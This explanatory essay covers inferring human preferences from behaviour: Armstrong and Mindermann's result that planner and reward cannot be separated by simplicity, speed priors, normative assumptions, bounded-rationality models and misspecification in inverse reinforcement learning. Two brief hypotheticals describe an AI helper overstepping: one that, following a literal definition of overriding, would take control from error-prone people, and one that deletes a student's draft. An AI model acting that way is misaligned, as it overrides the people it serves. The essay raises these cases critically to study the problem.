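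A reversed pair can plausibly explain what someone does. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens could beat. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think she is ahead because so few hands beat hers. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites. People would normally work out which goal she has by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that interpreting her this way already takes many assumptions about how people work.

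Pairs of nearly the same length can still differ greatly in probability. If c is 20 bits, a difference of 5c is 100 bits, and a weight of 2^-length makes the shorter pair about 10^30 times as probable. A simplicity prior would therefore still pick the sensible pair if it were the shortest. To show that the prior picks a degenerate pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the premise that sensible pairs are longer than degenerate ones. They conjecture this and give informal reasons for it.

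### Five readings of the sleep rule

Suppose again that the tea drinker has coffee after every short night and tea on all other mornings. The bit counts below are invented. The program for this policy takes 80 bits, 65 of them to define "short night". The greedy planner takes 15 bits, and each minus sign takes 2.

| Reading | Planner (bits) | Reward (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit with no goal | 85 | 5 | 90 |
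| Wants tea but slips when tired | 88 | 10 | 98 |
| Wants coffee when tired (the greedy pair) | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Wants coffee but holds back unless tired | 90 | 12 | 102 |
| Wants to avoid whatever they do (the mirror pair) | 17 | 87 | 104 |

"Wants coffee when tired" is the greedy pair. Its reward function gives 1 to coffee after a short night and 1 to tea otherwise, so it gives 1 to whatever the policy does. A degenerate pair therefore need not be absurd when each choice stands alone, but it becomes absurd when a goal takes several steps. Someone who walks to the shop in the rain to buy coffee beans wants the coffee, but under the greedy reward function, they value every step of the walk for its own sake.

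"Wants coffee but holds back unless tired" reverses "wants tea but slips when tired". In the first explanation, the person mistakenly believes that coffee is bad for them and stops believing it after a short night. In the second, they lose self-control after a short night.

The habit reading leads by 8 bits, or 256 to one. This lead isn't meaningful, because the counts are invented and different ones would have put another reading first. All five totals lie within 14 bits of each other because most of each total comes from defining a short night, which every reading needs. Recording more mornings would not separate the readings, because all five give every record the same probability, and Bayes' rule therefore leaves their relative odds unchanged from the prior.

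### Adding a charge for running time

The greedy pair seems easy to rule out with a speed prior. To find the action with the highest reward, the greedy planner computes the reward of every available action, and each computation runs the program for π again. With eight actions, the pair runs π eight times to choose an action that π alone would choose in one run.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two complexity measures that penalize running time. The first, Kt, adds log2 t to the combined length of the programs for the planner and the reward function, where t is the time it takes to run the planner on the reward function. The second, which they write KT, adds t instead.

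| Pair | Extra under Kt | Extra under KT, if π takes 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Greedy, 8 actions | log2 8 = 3 bits | 7,000 bits |
| Mirror, 8 actions | log2 8 = 3 bits | 7,000 bits |

The habit planner doesn't use its reward function, so it takes the same time to run as π. One degenerate pair that the time penalty doesn't rule out is enough for the argument. Kt doesn't rule out the other two either, because their penalty of 3 bits is less than the uncertainty in any program length. For the tea drinker, who has two drinks to choose from, the penalty is 1 bit.

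Under KT the greedy and mirror pairs would lose heavily, but a small change to the programs avoids the charge. It works as follows.

1. Write the reward function as a wrapper around the program for π. The wrapper takes a situation and an action, runs π, and returns 1 if the action matches and 0 if it does not.
2. Give the planner the source code of the reward function instead of only its values.
3. Have the planner check whether the code has the form of this wrapper. If it does, the planner takes out the program for π, runs it once, and performs the resulting action.
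4. If the code has any other form, the planner compares the rewards of all the actions as before.

The modified planner always gives the same answer as the greedy one, so they are mathematically the same planner, but it now takes barely longer than π. This trick only works if planners can read source code. If they can only query the reward of one action at a time, the greedy and mirror pairs are still penalized under KT.

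A more general argument makes the appendix almost unnecessary. For any compatible pair, however sensible, running the planner on the reward function computes π, so that whole computation can be placed inside the habit planner and paired with a reward of zero. The new pair takes a few more bits and essentially the same time. This works under Kt, KT, and the weights of both S_Kt and S_Fast, though S_Fast counts the extra bits twice. Therefore, no measure that depends only on the length and running time of the combined program can rank a sensible pair far ahead of a habit.

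Armstrong and Mindermann also consider limiting the complexity of only one half of the pair. Requiring a simple reward function favors the habit pair, whose reward function is zero, the simplest possible. Requiring a simple planner favors the greedy pair. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but allow mixtures of them. For example, the tea drinker could follow a goalless habit on some days of the week and greedily want whatever they do on the others. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most proposals of this sort come from a wish to escape the result, not from any view about what planners and rewards are. That seems fair, although it doesn't rule out a principled measure.

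### How far the choice of language matters

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the sensible pair is extremely short in some languages, and claim only that we should not expect this of a typical language. The reviewer who recognised the regret bound also raised this point, noting that one constant has to cover all the routine operations and could therefore be large. Armstrong and Mindermann had given no upper limit for it. If c were 1,000 bits, calling the degenerate pairs "among the simplest" would be a weak claim, since up to 2^(ℓ + 4000) programs could be as short.

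This worry seems minor for ordinary programming languages, because returning zero, comparing a few numbers and reversing a sign each take a few dozen characters in any of them. It is harder to say whether an ordinary programming language is the right standard. In a language with built-in words for "temptation", "habit" and "regret", a sensible account of the tea drinker might take one line, while a strange goal would need a long definition.

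Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, thinks the sensible account feels simple to us because our brains specialise in understanding people. For the same reason, most people find the god Thor a simpler explanation of thunder than Maxwell's equations, although a program for an angry, humanlike god would be enormously longer than one for the equations. On this view, choosing a language with human psychology built in gives the observer background knowledge about people. There is nothing wrong with doing so, but it is no longer a preference for simplicity.

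A preference for simplicity can do little to separate the original pair from the reversed one, because which of them carries the minus signs is a matter of convention. Economists usually write problems as maximising utility and engineers often write them as minimising cost, and a language built for either group would shift the comparison by a few bits. A conclusion about whether someone wants tea or wants to avoid it should not depend on the choice of language.

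### Noise and incomplete records

Real people are not deterministic, and nobody knows anyone's whole policy. Neither fact rescues the inference.

With noise, the policy gives a probability for each action. The habit planner can return these probabilities as easily as it returned fixed actions. The greedy pair can use the formula for noisy rationality, with the reward of each action set to the natural logarithm of its probability. With α = 1, rewards of ln 0.9 ≈ -0.11 for tea and ln 0.1 ≈ -2.30 for coffee give tea on exactly 90% of mornings. (Dividing the rewards by three and setting α to 3 keeps the rewards between -1 and 1 without changing the probabilities.) So the 40-bit rule "tea with probability 0.9" has its own three degenerate readings, each a few bits longer than the rule.

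An observer who assumes noisy rationality can learn something about a person's goals from the odds of their choices, but less than it seems. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the complete policy determines only the differences between the values of actions, and an action's value includes everything the person expects to follow from it. Suppose we add 1 unit of reward for grinding coffee beans and subtract 1 unit at the next step, whatever the person does then. If the person doesn't discount the future, their choices stay the same, even though the original reward function describes someone who likes coffee and the new one describes someone who also likes grinding beans. The person's beliefs and discount rate are also unknown. Economists usually assume that beliefs match the true probabilities. They may instead treat the reward as known and infer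 the beliefs, for example by assuming that a player who is serving gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

Incomplete records can only leave more possibilities open. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that covers records of any length. Suppose two worlds produce the same distribution of records, but the person is better off with tea in one and with coffee in the other. A procedure that uses only the record must answer "tea" with the same probability in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong half the time or more. The proof does not rule out using other kinds of evidence, such as reliable statements by the person or experiments on what they do in new conditions.

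In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer already knows the person's full policy, which covers what they would do in any experiment and what they would say in answer to any question. If the tea drinker sighs over a coffee and says "I really wanted tea", the sigh and the sentence are two more actions, and the habit pair reproduces them too. They are evidence about what the person wants only if we assume that people who say such things usually mean them. Almost everyone would accept that assumption, but it isn't part of the policy.

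The setting also leaves out people who are still finding out what suits them, though Armstrong and Mindermann say that their results extend to policies that depend on the past. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study such learners, assuming either that the learner's average regret approaches zero over time or that the learner settles into noisy rationality. In each case they prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward function and show that other guarantees are impossible. The assumption that the learner improves limits which planners are considered, as the list of permitted planners did for Evans and colleagues.

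### Whether sensible pairs are longer

The weakest premise is the conjecture that a sensible pair is longer than a degenerate one. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by asking how much immediate reward a person gives up in each situation s:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) - max over actions a of R(s, a).

B is 0 everywhere for the habit pair, since every reward is zero, and for the greedy pair, which always takes the best immediate reward. It is -1 everywhere for the mirror pair. For a sensible account of a real person, B would be a long, irregular list of every bias, slip and reasonable sacrifice, such as the walk to the shop.

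A sensible pair determines both π and B. If B remains complicated even given π, the pair must contain more information than π alone, so it must be longer than the degenerate pairs. The formal condition is that the shortest program for π and B together is longer than ℓ + 5c bits.

The sleep rule doesn't meet this condition. If the person wants tea but slips when tired, B is -1 whenever they drink coffee and 0 otherwise, so specifying B takes a few bits once the policy is known. That is why "wants tea but slips when tired" was not noticeably longer than the others in the table. The conjecture is about whole human beings, so no toy example can test it.

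The reviewer called the condition a strong, unjustified assumption and thought the authors had chosen the number 5 to make the proof work. The reviewer found the authors' response convincing and raised the paper's score. Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without any data on humans.

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* restates the case without the function B. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's behaviour, so no one can infer them from behaviour alone. A reader objected that behaviour also contains much information unrelated to preferences. The reply was that the hypothesis "people are always fully rational and always do what they want" accounts for all of that behaviour and is simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

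Armstrong's toy model shows where the additional information is. Someone is bidding for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. Suppose, with made-up prices, that the person bids 8 euros for milk chocolate and 6 for dark. They add a euro just after the auctioneer mentions a high number and subtract one after a low number. There are two explanations for the extra euro. It may be anchoring, a bias towards numbers one has just heard, or the person may enjoy naming such numbers. There are three explanations for the 8 and the 6.

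- The person prefers milk chocolate.
- The person prefers dark chocolate, but is biased by the words on the labels. "Sweet" adds 2 euros to the 6 they think milk chocolate is worth, and "sour" takes 2 from the 8 they think dark chocolate is worth.
- The person prefers dark chocolate when it has no label, but really does enjoy chocolate more when someone calls it sweet.

That makes six pairs of planner and reward function with identical bids. Picking one takes about 2.6 bits that the bids don't supply.

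An experimenter might let the bidder choose which number the auctioneer mentions. Someone who enjoys naming nearby numbers should ask for a low one and save money. Someone with an anchoring bias would either ask for their own valuation, to cancel the bias, or not care. The test would not settle the matter, because we could still describe the second person as fully rational by adding a preference for hearing one's own valuation. Armstrong admits that this addition looks contrived, but he thinks it does so only because we assume that people want money and are fairly good at getting it.

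### The comparison with physics

One critic has replied that the same argument would show that simplicity can't help anyone find the laws of nature, a conclusion few philosophers of science would accept. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining initial conditions with laws, much as a planner and a reward function are combined to explain a person's behavior. This explanation also has degenerate versions. The initial conditions could be an empty void and the law could specify everything that happens, or the initial conditions could already contain the whole of history and the law could do nothing. Both versions take only slightly more bits than the shortest program for that history.

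The critic then disputes the reasons for thinking that sensible pairs are longer. A sensible account of a person is complicated, but so is the person's policy, and only the difference in complexity matters. The account contains information that the policy lacks, but so does every program that produces the policy, since many programs do so and each specifies details that the policy leaves open. Economists and philosophers have failed to find a simple account, much as physicists have failed to finish theirs. These reasons therefore don't rule out that the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. If it is, every degenerate pair would contain a hidden copy of the sensible pair and would be longer by the few bits needed to hide it.

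The reply is correct about the logic. Saying that π and B together need many more bits than π alone denies that the sensible pair is the shortest program for π, so the condition can't be used as independent evidence for the conjecture. Supporters of the conjecture answer that nobody has found a short program that derives biases from behaviour. But failed searches are poor evidence about program length, as the pseudorandom generators showed, and such a program might exist with a full model of the brain as an intermediate step.

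Even if the critic's hypothesis were true, it would not help much. The sensible pair would be shorter than the habit pair by the length of a zero reward and an instruction to ignore it, perhaps ten or twenty bits. It would be shorter than its own reversal by a couple of minus signs, or longer by the same amount in a language that works with costs. Simplicity would favor the right answer, but the choice of reference machine can reverse differences this small, so the result could not be trusted.

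Physics doesn't face the same difficulty, because physicists see the same law applied to many different inputs, namely the states of the world at different times and places. A law that ignored its input would need a separate clause for each one. Someone observing a person sees only one planner applied to one reward function, and never learns what that planner would have done with another. If we could watch one person's mind pursue a thousand different goals that we already knew, we could quickly rule out a planner that ignored its input.

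The two cases also differ in what the explanation is for. A physicist who wants only forecasts can accept a degenerate split, since it forecasts the same events. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which people adopt to predict behaviour, from a stance they adopt to find out which preferences to satisfy. The critic rightly points out that physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different, and that under the degenerate law nothing would have changed. But physicists can test many such claims by experiment. Putting a person in new conditions reveals more of their policy, but all the compatible pairs already agree about the policy, so the results cannot distinguish between them.

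The critic eventually doubted that simplicity alone is enough, partly because of the simulated reasoners in the universal prior, and thought a speed prior might do better. But a habit planner can contain a fast program for someone's choices as easily as a slow one. A speed prior may also count against a sensible pair of planner and goal. If a person plans carefully but a quick rule of thumb would give the same answers, the penalty on time favours the rule of thumb, and nobody can infer a goal from it.

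A case about charity makes the critic's position more attractive. Someone says they care about the poor, but they give little, give it in public, and never check whether it does any good. One account is that they do care, with a separate excuse for each of these facts. A shorter account is that they want other people to think they care. Most of us would accept the shorter one, apparently because it is simpler. But in both accounts the person is fairly competent at getting what they want. "They want whatever they do" is no longer than either account, and we never considered it. Simplicity appears to work well once something else has excluded the degenerate pairs.

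### Parts without labels

Even finding the shortest program that predicts a person's behavior might not tell us their goals. For the person walking to a café in the last section, that program probably contains a route-finder and the number of one square on the map. The natural reading is that the number is the person's goal, but in the habit reading it is a constant in a planner that has no goals, and in the reversed reading it marks the place the person most wants to avoid. The program is the same in all three readings apart from a few bits, and the readings differ only in which part of it we call the reward.

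In a talk on the result, Armstrong makes this point with a diagram of an agent whose design is fully known. Observations feed into knowledge, information also alters preferences, and knowledge and preferences together select an action. Without the labels, we couldn't tell which box was knowledge and which was preferences, because both have the same connections. Real components have parts of their own, so there are even more possible labellings. Similarly, we could infer Alice's goal from a variable named "probability of winning" in her poker algorithm only if we were sure that the variable means what its name suggests.

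Filan, whose loss bounds for S_Kt appeared earlier, objected after the talk that this treats anything in the head that affects decisions as a possible preference. Our ordinary notion of preference is richer. If you prefer something, for instance, you are more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion is necessary. He said knowing how the parts connect already excludes a huge number of readings, though not nearly enough, and each further fact about what preferences are like would exclude more.

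Filan's condition would exclude the mirror pair, and a requirement that people want something would exclude the habit pair. But no one derives these requirements from program length or running time. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* calls them normative assumptions, which distinguish between pairs that no observation can tell apart. In much of the later work, researchers accept that they need such assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for example, cites the result as a reason not to rely on behaviour alone, and its method learns how people act on their goals from cases where the goals are already known.

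## What further assumptions can settle

An obvious source of normative assumptions is the way people judge one another. If the tea drinker puts salt in the cup one morning and sugar on all the others, nearly everyone would call the salt a mistake and the sugar a success. Those two judgments rule out all three degenerate pairs, because the person never makes a mistake in the habit and greedy pairs, and every action is a mistake in the mirror pair.

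### Judgements about mistakes

People often agree about such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, since behaviour alone can't show what counts as a mistake. An observer could borrow these assumptions by collecting many verdicts and accepting only pairs of planner and reward function that reproduce both the verdicts and the behaviour. Under the sleep rule, the verdict that coffee after a short night is a slip would exclude "wants coffee when tired", but not a habit planner paired with a reward function that favours tea. That pair is a poor account of how the person decides, but it gives the right goal if the verdict is right.

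However, the verdicts vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. The paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers conflict with expected utility theory. A goal inferred from such verdicts would therefore partly reflect who the judges were and which arguments they had just heard.

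Agreeing that something is a mistake also doesn't tell us how large the mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The number is clearly irrelevant, but to learn what a box of chocolates is worth to one person, the observer has to know how far the number moved that person's bid. The effect also seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

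An observer could instead rely on the person's own corrections, though these are fallible. Most of us would believe the tea drinker who says on the way out that the coffee was a slip. But people have blind spots about their own biases, and even the order of the questions can change how they assess their values. Someone who avoids coffee because they wrongly blame it for their headaches won't correct any of their 900 tea mornings. They might correct all of them after talking to a doctor, so the inferred goal depends on when the observer asks.

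A helper who relies on corrections may also be able to influence them. Suppose a helper's advertising makes the tea drinker buy coffee every day. The person may now want coffee, or they may still want tea and the advertising has overridden their choice. The purchases fit both explanations equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting someone in a situation where their behaviour scores badly by their own reward function. This definition separates the two cases only if we already know the reward function. Oddly, it also counts failing to make an irrational person fully rational as overriding them. A helper who follows it literally would have a reason to take control away from anyone who makes mistakes.

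### Looking inside the agent

We could look at how Alice arrived at her call in the poker game instead of judging the call itself. Her full house loses to just one of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could be holding. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs she might be running.

- The money program estimates her chance of winning from the cards. It calls if the chance is above one half and folds otherwise.
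- The love program estimates her chance of winning from how Bob is behaving. It calls if the chance is below one half and folds otherwise.

The money program calls because the cards give Alice a 99.9% chance of winning. The love program also calls, because Bob's confidence suggests that she will lose. In some other hands, the two programs choose different actions.

| Alice's cards | Bob's betting | Money program | Love program |
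|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Confident | Call | Call |
| Weak | Confident | Fold | Call |
| Strong | Hesitant | Call | Fold |
| Weak | Hesitant | Fold | Fold |

An observer who saw Alice play a few more hands could therefore tell the programs apart without examining her program directly. Examining it is quicker, and can also distinguish mechanisms that would behave alike in every hand. For instance, if the program never uses Bob's behaviour as an input, Alice can't have called because of his confidence.

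The earlier problem of missing labels applies here too, because we have assumed that the variable names are correct. Suppose Alice wants to lose but learned the ranking of poker hands upside down, so she thinks a full house is almost worthless. Her program also computes a number from the cards and calls when it is high. Here the number stands for the chance of losing, but the program is line for line the same as the one for winning money.

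We might try to infer what the number means from the fact that it is high when Alice is about to win. That fits an accurate estimate of her chance of winning, but also an inverted estimate of her chance of losing. To choose between them, we have to assume that people's estimates are mostly accurate, or that someone who keeps collecting the pot eventually notices. These assumptions about people are reasonable, but the program doesn't establish them. The problem is harder with a real Alice, because neurons don't have variable names.

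### People who can only think so far

Another way to narrow the choice of planners is to assume that people make mistakes because thinking takes time and effort. This resembles a speed prior, but it limits the planner's computation rather than that of the whole explanation. It therefore changes the forecasts, which now include more errors on harder problems.

Suppose one explanation lets a chess player examine 20 positions before each move and another allows 40. Even if the second program takes twice as long to run, S_Kt penalises it by only one bit. But the explanations make different predictions about problems that take 30 positions to solve. If the player solves ten such problems, and a player limited to 20 positions would have an even chance of guessing each answer, the successes give ten bits of evidence for the larger limit. The limit we infer then depends mainly on the player's behaviour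 and very little on the speed penalty.

Psychologists such as Thomas Griffiths and Falk Lieder have developed this idea under the name resource rationality. In one version, a person picks the amount of thinking that gives the best result after subtracting a penalty for the thinking. Suppose a shop has 100 teas, the value of each to the customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each tasting subtracts 0.01. The best of n teas is worth n / (n + 1) on average. A ninth tasting adds 0.011 to that average and a tenth adds 0.009, so a customer who decides in advance how many to taste should stop at nine. They will leave without their favourite 91% of the time, although they have made no mistake. An observer who took the purchase as proof of what the customer likes best would usually be wrong.

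The customer's behaviour depends only on the ratio between how much they dislike tasting and how much they value a good tea. Someone who cares little about tea can therefore stop at the same point as someone who cares a lot but finds tasting a chore. More broadly, many biases might turn out to be a good use of limited computation in the environment where humans evolved, which would give us a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think this prior would be extremely difficult to work out in practice, and that the approach wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

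We also can't infer what someone wants from a limit on their thinking alone. A planner that looks nine teas ahead for the worst one has the same limit as one that looks nine ahead for the best. In the experiments that follow, the researchers also assume the agent is trying to get what it wants, and this extra assumption excludes the mirror pair.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans a little, acts, and plans again. The agent draws a random search budget, averaging 38 states with the paper's usual settings, and looks for a promising state within it. It then follows that partial plan until the plan ends or something unexpected happens. The observer simulates many such agents with different goals and keeps the ones whose actions match the observed behaviour.

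In one of their puzzles, an agent must collect a gem from a maze with locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that doesn't look far enough ahead may use its only key on the first door and never reach the gem. The model can still infer which gem the agent wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed ten paths, six of them clumsy or unsuccessful, to eight people and asked them to guess the goal as each path unfolded. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human guess, compared with 0.51 for noisy rationality. When an agent turned back for a key it had missed, for example, people's guesses and the model's probabilities shifted quickly. The probabilities from noisy rationality did not, because it treats turning back as a fairly likely random slip.

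Agreement with eight people is limited evidence, and it doesn't show that the inferred goals are right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured accuracy on paths with known goals, across four kinds of puzzle. Their limited planner did far better than an ordinary noisy-rationality method in three of them, but mainly because that method couldn't finish its calculations. They also tested a version of noisy rationality that was given, in advance, the states the agents would visit. Three quarters of the way through the paths, this version picked the right goal more often than the limited planner in all four puzzles, for instance 80% of the time against 74% in the maze with keys. No real observer knows those states in advance, so the limited planner is more practical, but the comparison doesn't show that noise is a worse account of these agents' mistakes.

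The limited planner's accuracy also depends on how well its assumptions match the way the agent searches. In a puzzle where agents stack lettered blocks to spell one of five possible words, it picked the right word 87% of the time when it assumed the right rule of thumb for judging progress. Accuracy fell to 43% when the agents used a cruder rule, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of this fall to the agents behaving more randomly. With five people, whose exact way of planning was unknown, accuracy was 73% on the blocks and 79% in the maze.

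Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer the budget itself. In their example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the orange one is harder to find. The route to the orange star is no longer than before, so its value hasn't changed. Noisy rationality can't explain the switch, because it bases the probability of a choice only on its value. A short search budget can explain it, and in that case a hint at the start could help the agent.

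Their method averages the forecasts of planners with different budgets and learns how common each budget is. Many search methods can stop at any point and still give an answer, so a single long search also provides the answers for all the shorter ones, which avoids the slow process of running a separate search for each budget. Jacob and colleagues compared the method with models that explain differences in behaviour by the level of noise in the maze and the colour game, and in chess by a setting that balances exploring new moves against trusting the search so far. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with people in the last two tasks grouped by skill.

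| Task | Same search depth for everyone | Inferred noise or search setting | Inferred budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step in a maze | 16 | 20 | 44 |
| Which colour a speaker means | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Next move in chess | 43.6 | 43.8 | 44.2 |

The large advantage in the maze comes from artificial agents that Jacob and colleagues built to plan exactly as their model assumes. With real people the gain was less than half a percentage point, and in the colour game it became a loss when the researchers grouped the rounds by difficulty instead of skill.

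The budgets themselves are better evidence that the model captures something about people. In chess, the inferred budget was larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents, and in games with more time per move. A measure of thinking should increase in these cases, although the rival search setting showed a similar, weaker pattern. In the colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. The weakest players seemed to use each colour's ordinary name, while some of the stronger players considered how the listener would interpret the name.

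None of this tests whether the method finds the right goal in people. Jacob and colleagues assumed that chess players want to win. In the maze, the method had to infer how much the agents valued each exit. It recovered their budgets almost perfectly, so Jacob and colleagues attribute its wrong predictions entirely to errors in the inferred values. Even with a planner of exactly the right form, the method inferred how far the agents looked ahead more accurately than what they wanted.

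An observer who wrongly assumes limited thinking will mistake other causes for it. Someone who never goes to a café at the end of a complicated route may dislike the coffee there. An observer whose model can explain this only by a small thinking budget will conclude that the person can't find the way, and a helper who relies on that model will keep offering directions. A good test would be to move the café to the end of a simple route of the same length. The person should then start going there if a small budget was keeping them away, but not if they dislike the coffee.

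### Learning the planner from examples

Each of these models allows only the mistakes that someone thought to include. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who attributes the delay to a preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A helper acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

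A known bias can, however, make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person choosing between routes near a hole. A fully rational person would keep away from the hole whichever of two rewards they valued more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, which reveals their preference.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. They trained a neural network to predict how an agent will move, given a map and a reward function. They still needed further assumptions, because any reward function fits the agent's behavior when paired with a suitable planner. They assumed that an agent plans the same way on similar maps, and tried two ways of starting the training. In one, they trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. In the other,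 they assumed that real agents are close to perfect planners, so they trained the network on simulated perfect planners and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

They tested both methods on twelve kinds of simulated agent, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, half of them with added noise. The second column of the table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals, averaged over all twelve. The last column shows how often each method predicted a perfect agent's next move after the walls on the map changed.

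| Method | Reward collected | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% | 61% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 80% | 60% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 90% | 62% |
| Learn the planner, starting from perfect planning | 86% | 64% |
| Learn the planner with no such start | 3% | 72% |

The method in the last row predicted behaviour best but was the worst at finding goals, and almost useless for that purpose. This is the clearest experimental case of the difference between predicting an agent's behaviour and knowing what it wants. The network had learned a planner and rewards that together gave good forecasts, but the rewards were useless on their own.

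Shah and colleagues were also cautious about the learned planners because the network only approximates planning, and they thought this lost more reward than learning the biases gained. For perfect agents, exact planning led to 98% of the maximum reward, against 87% for the network trained with known rewards. But in their own results, this holds only for agents without noise. For a noisily rational agent, the exact method led to only 9%, and its average over all twelve agents was 72%, well below both successful learned methods.

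All the agents were simulated, so it isn't clear how well this would work with people. Shah and colleagues admit that people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks, so a planner learned from one task could be wrong for another. Rewards are also hard to know outside a simulation. An experimenter can pay someone to reach a particular square, but still has to assume that the person wants the money.

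### How wrong a model of planning may be

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a fairly encouraging result for noisy rationality. If a person takes each available action at least some of the time, and the actions they take most often in each situation are exactly the best ones, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will infer a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. This holds even if the person's action frequencies don't follow the noisy-rationality formula. It therefore doesn't matter why the tea drinker has coffee on 100 mornings, as long as tea is the better choice. If they drink tea only because of a false belief about headaches, the condition fails and the observer infers the wrong goals.

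Ranking all policies correctly, and not just identifying the best ones, requires the stronger assumption that the person follows the formula exactly. The observer can still be wrong about the level of noise, because changing α rescales the rewards without changing the ranking. If the observer instead assumes perfect rationality, any error in that assumption can make the ranking wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how far inferred goals can be from the true ones. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, including noisy rationality, even an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy does not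 guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards.

This result is less serious for the tea drinker than it sounds, because the theorem rules out a guarantee that covers everyone but doesn't make every inference unreliable. If someone else drinks tea on 50.1% of mornings and the observer estimates 49.9%, the observer will conclude that this person prefers coffee, which is as wrong as the scale allows. The same error wouldn't change the ranking for someone who drinks tea on 90% of mornings. The scale also ignores the strength of a preference, so it counts reversing a trivial one as a complete failure. But the person at 50.1% may care a great deal and choose very erratically, which would make the mistake serious.

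Errors about how much a person discounts the future are harder to dismiss. Suppose the observer believes that each step of delay reduces a reward to 99% of its value. As before, the observer can add a reward for grinding coffee beans and take it back at the next step without changing any predicted choice. This time the reward is 990 units and the later loss is 1,000. If the true figure is 98%, the later loss is worth only 980, and grinding has a net value of 10. A helper who adopted this reward function and planned with the true discount rate would keep grinding beans.

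Skalse and Abate prove that every standard model has this problem, however small the error in the discount rate, because the added rewards can be any size. Estimates of human discount rates vary widely, so there will be some error in practice. A small mistake about the probabilities in the environment has the same effect. Suppose the observer thinks a shop has milk half the time, and adds a reward of 1,000 units for finding milk and a penalty of 1,000 for finding none. These would cancel out on average if the observer were right, but if the shop really has milk 51% of the time, they add an average of 20 units to each visit.

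These are worst cases, and they depend on reward functions with large terms that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of them. A preference for short descriptions could help, even though it could not choose the planner. Once the planner is fixed, adding 990 units and subtracting 1,000 makes the reward function longer without improving the forecasts, so a simplicity prior would favour the version without those terms. Any such restriction risks excluding the true reward function. For example, an observer who ruled out all rewards that nearly cancel would misunderstand someone who loves grinding the beans and hates cleaning the grinder.
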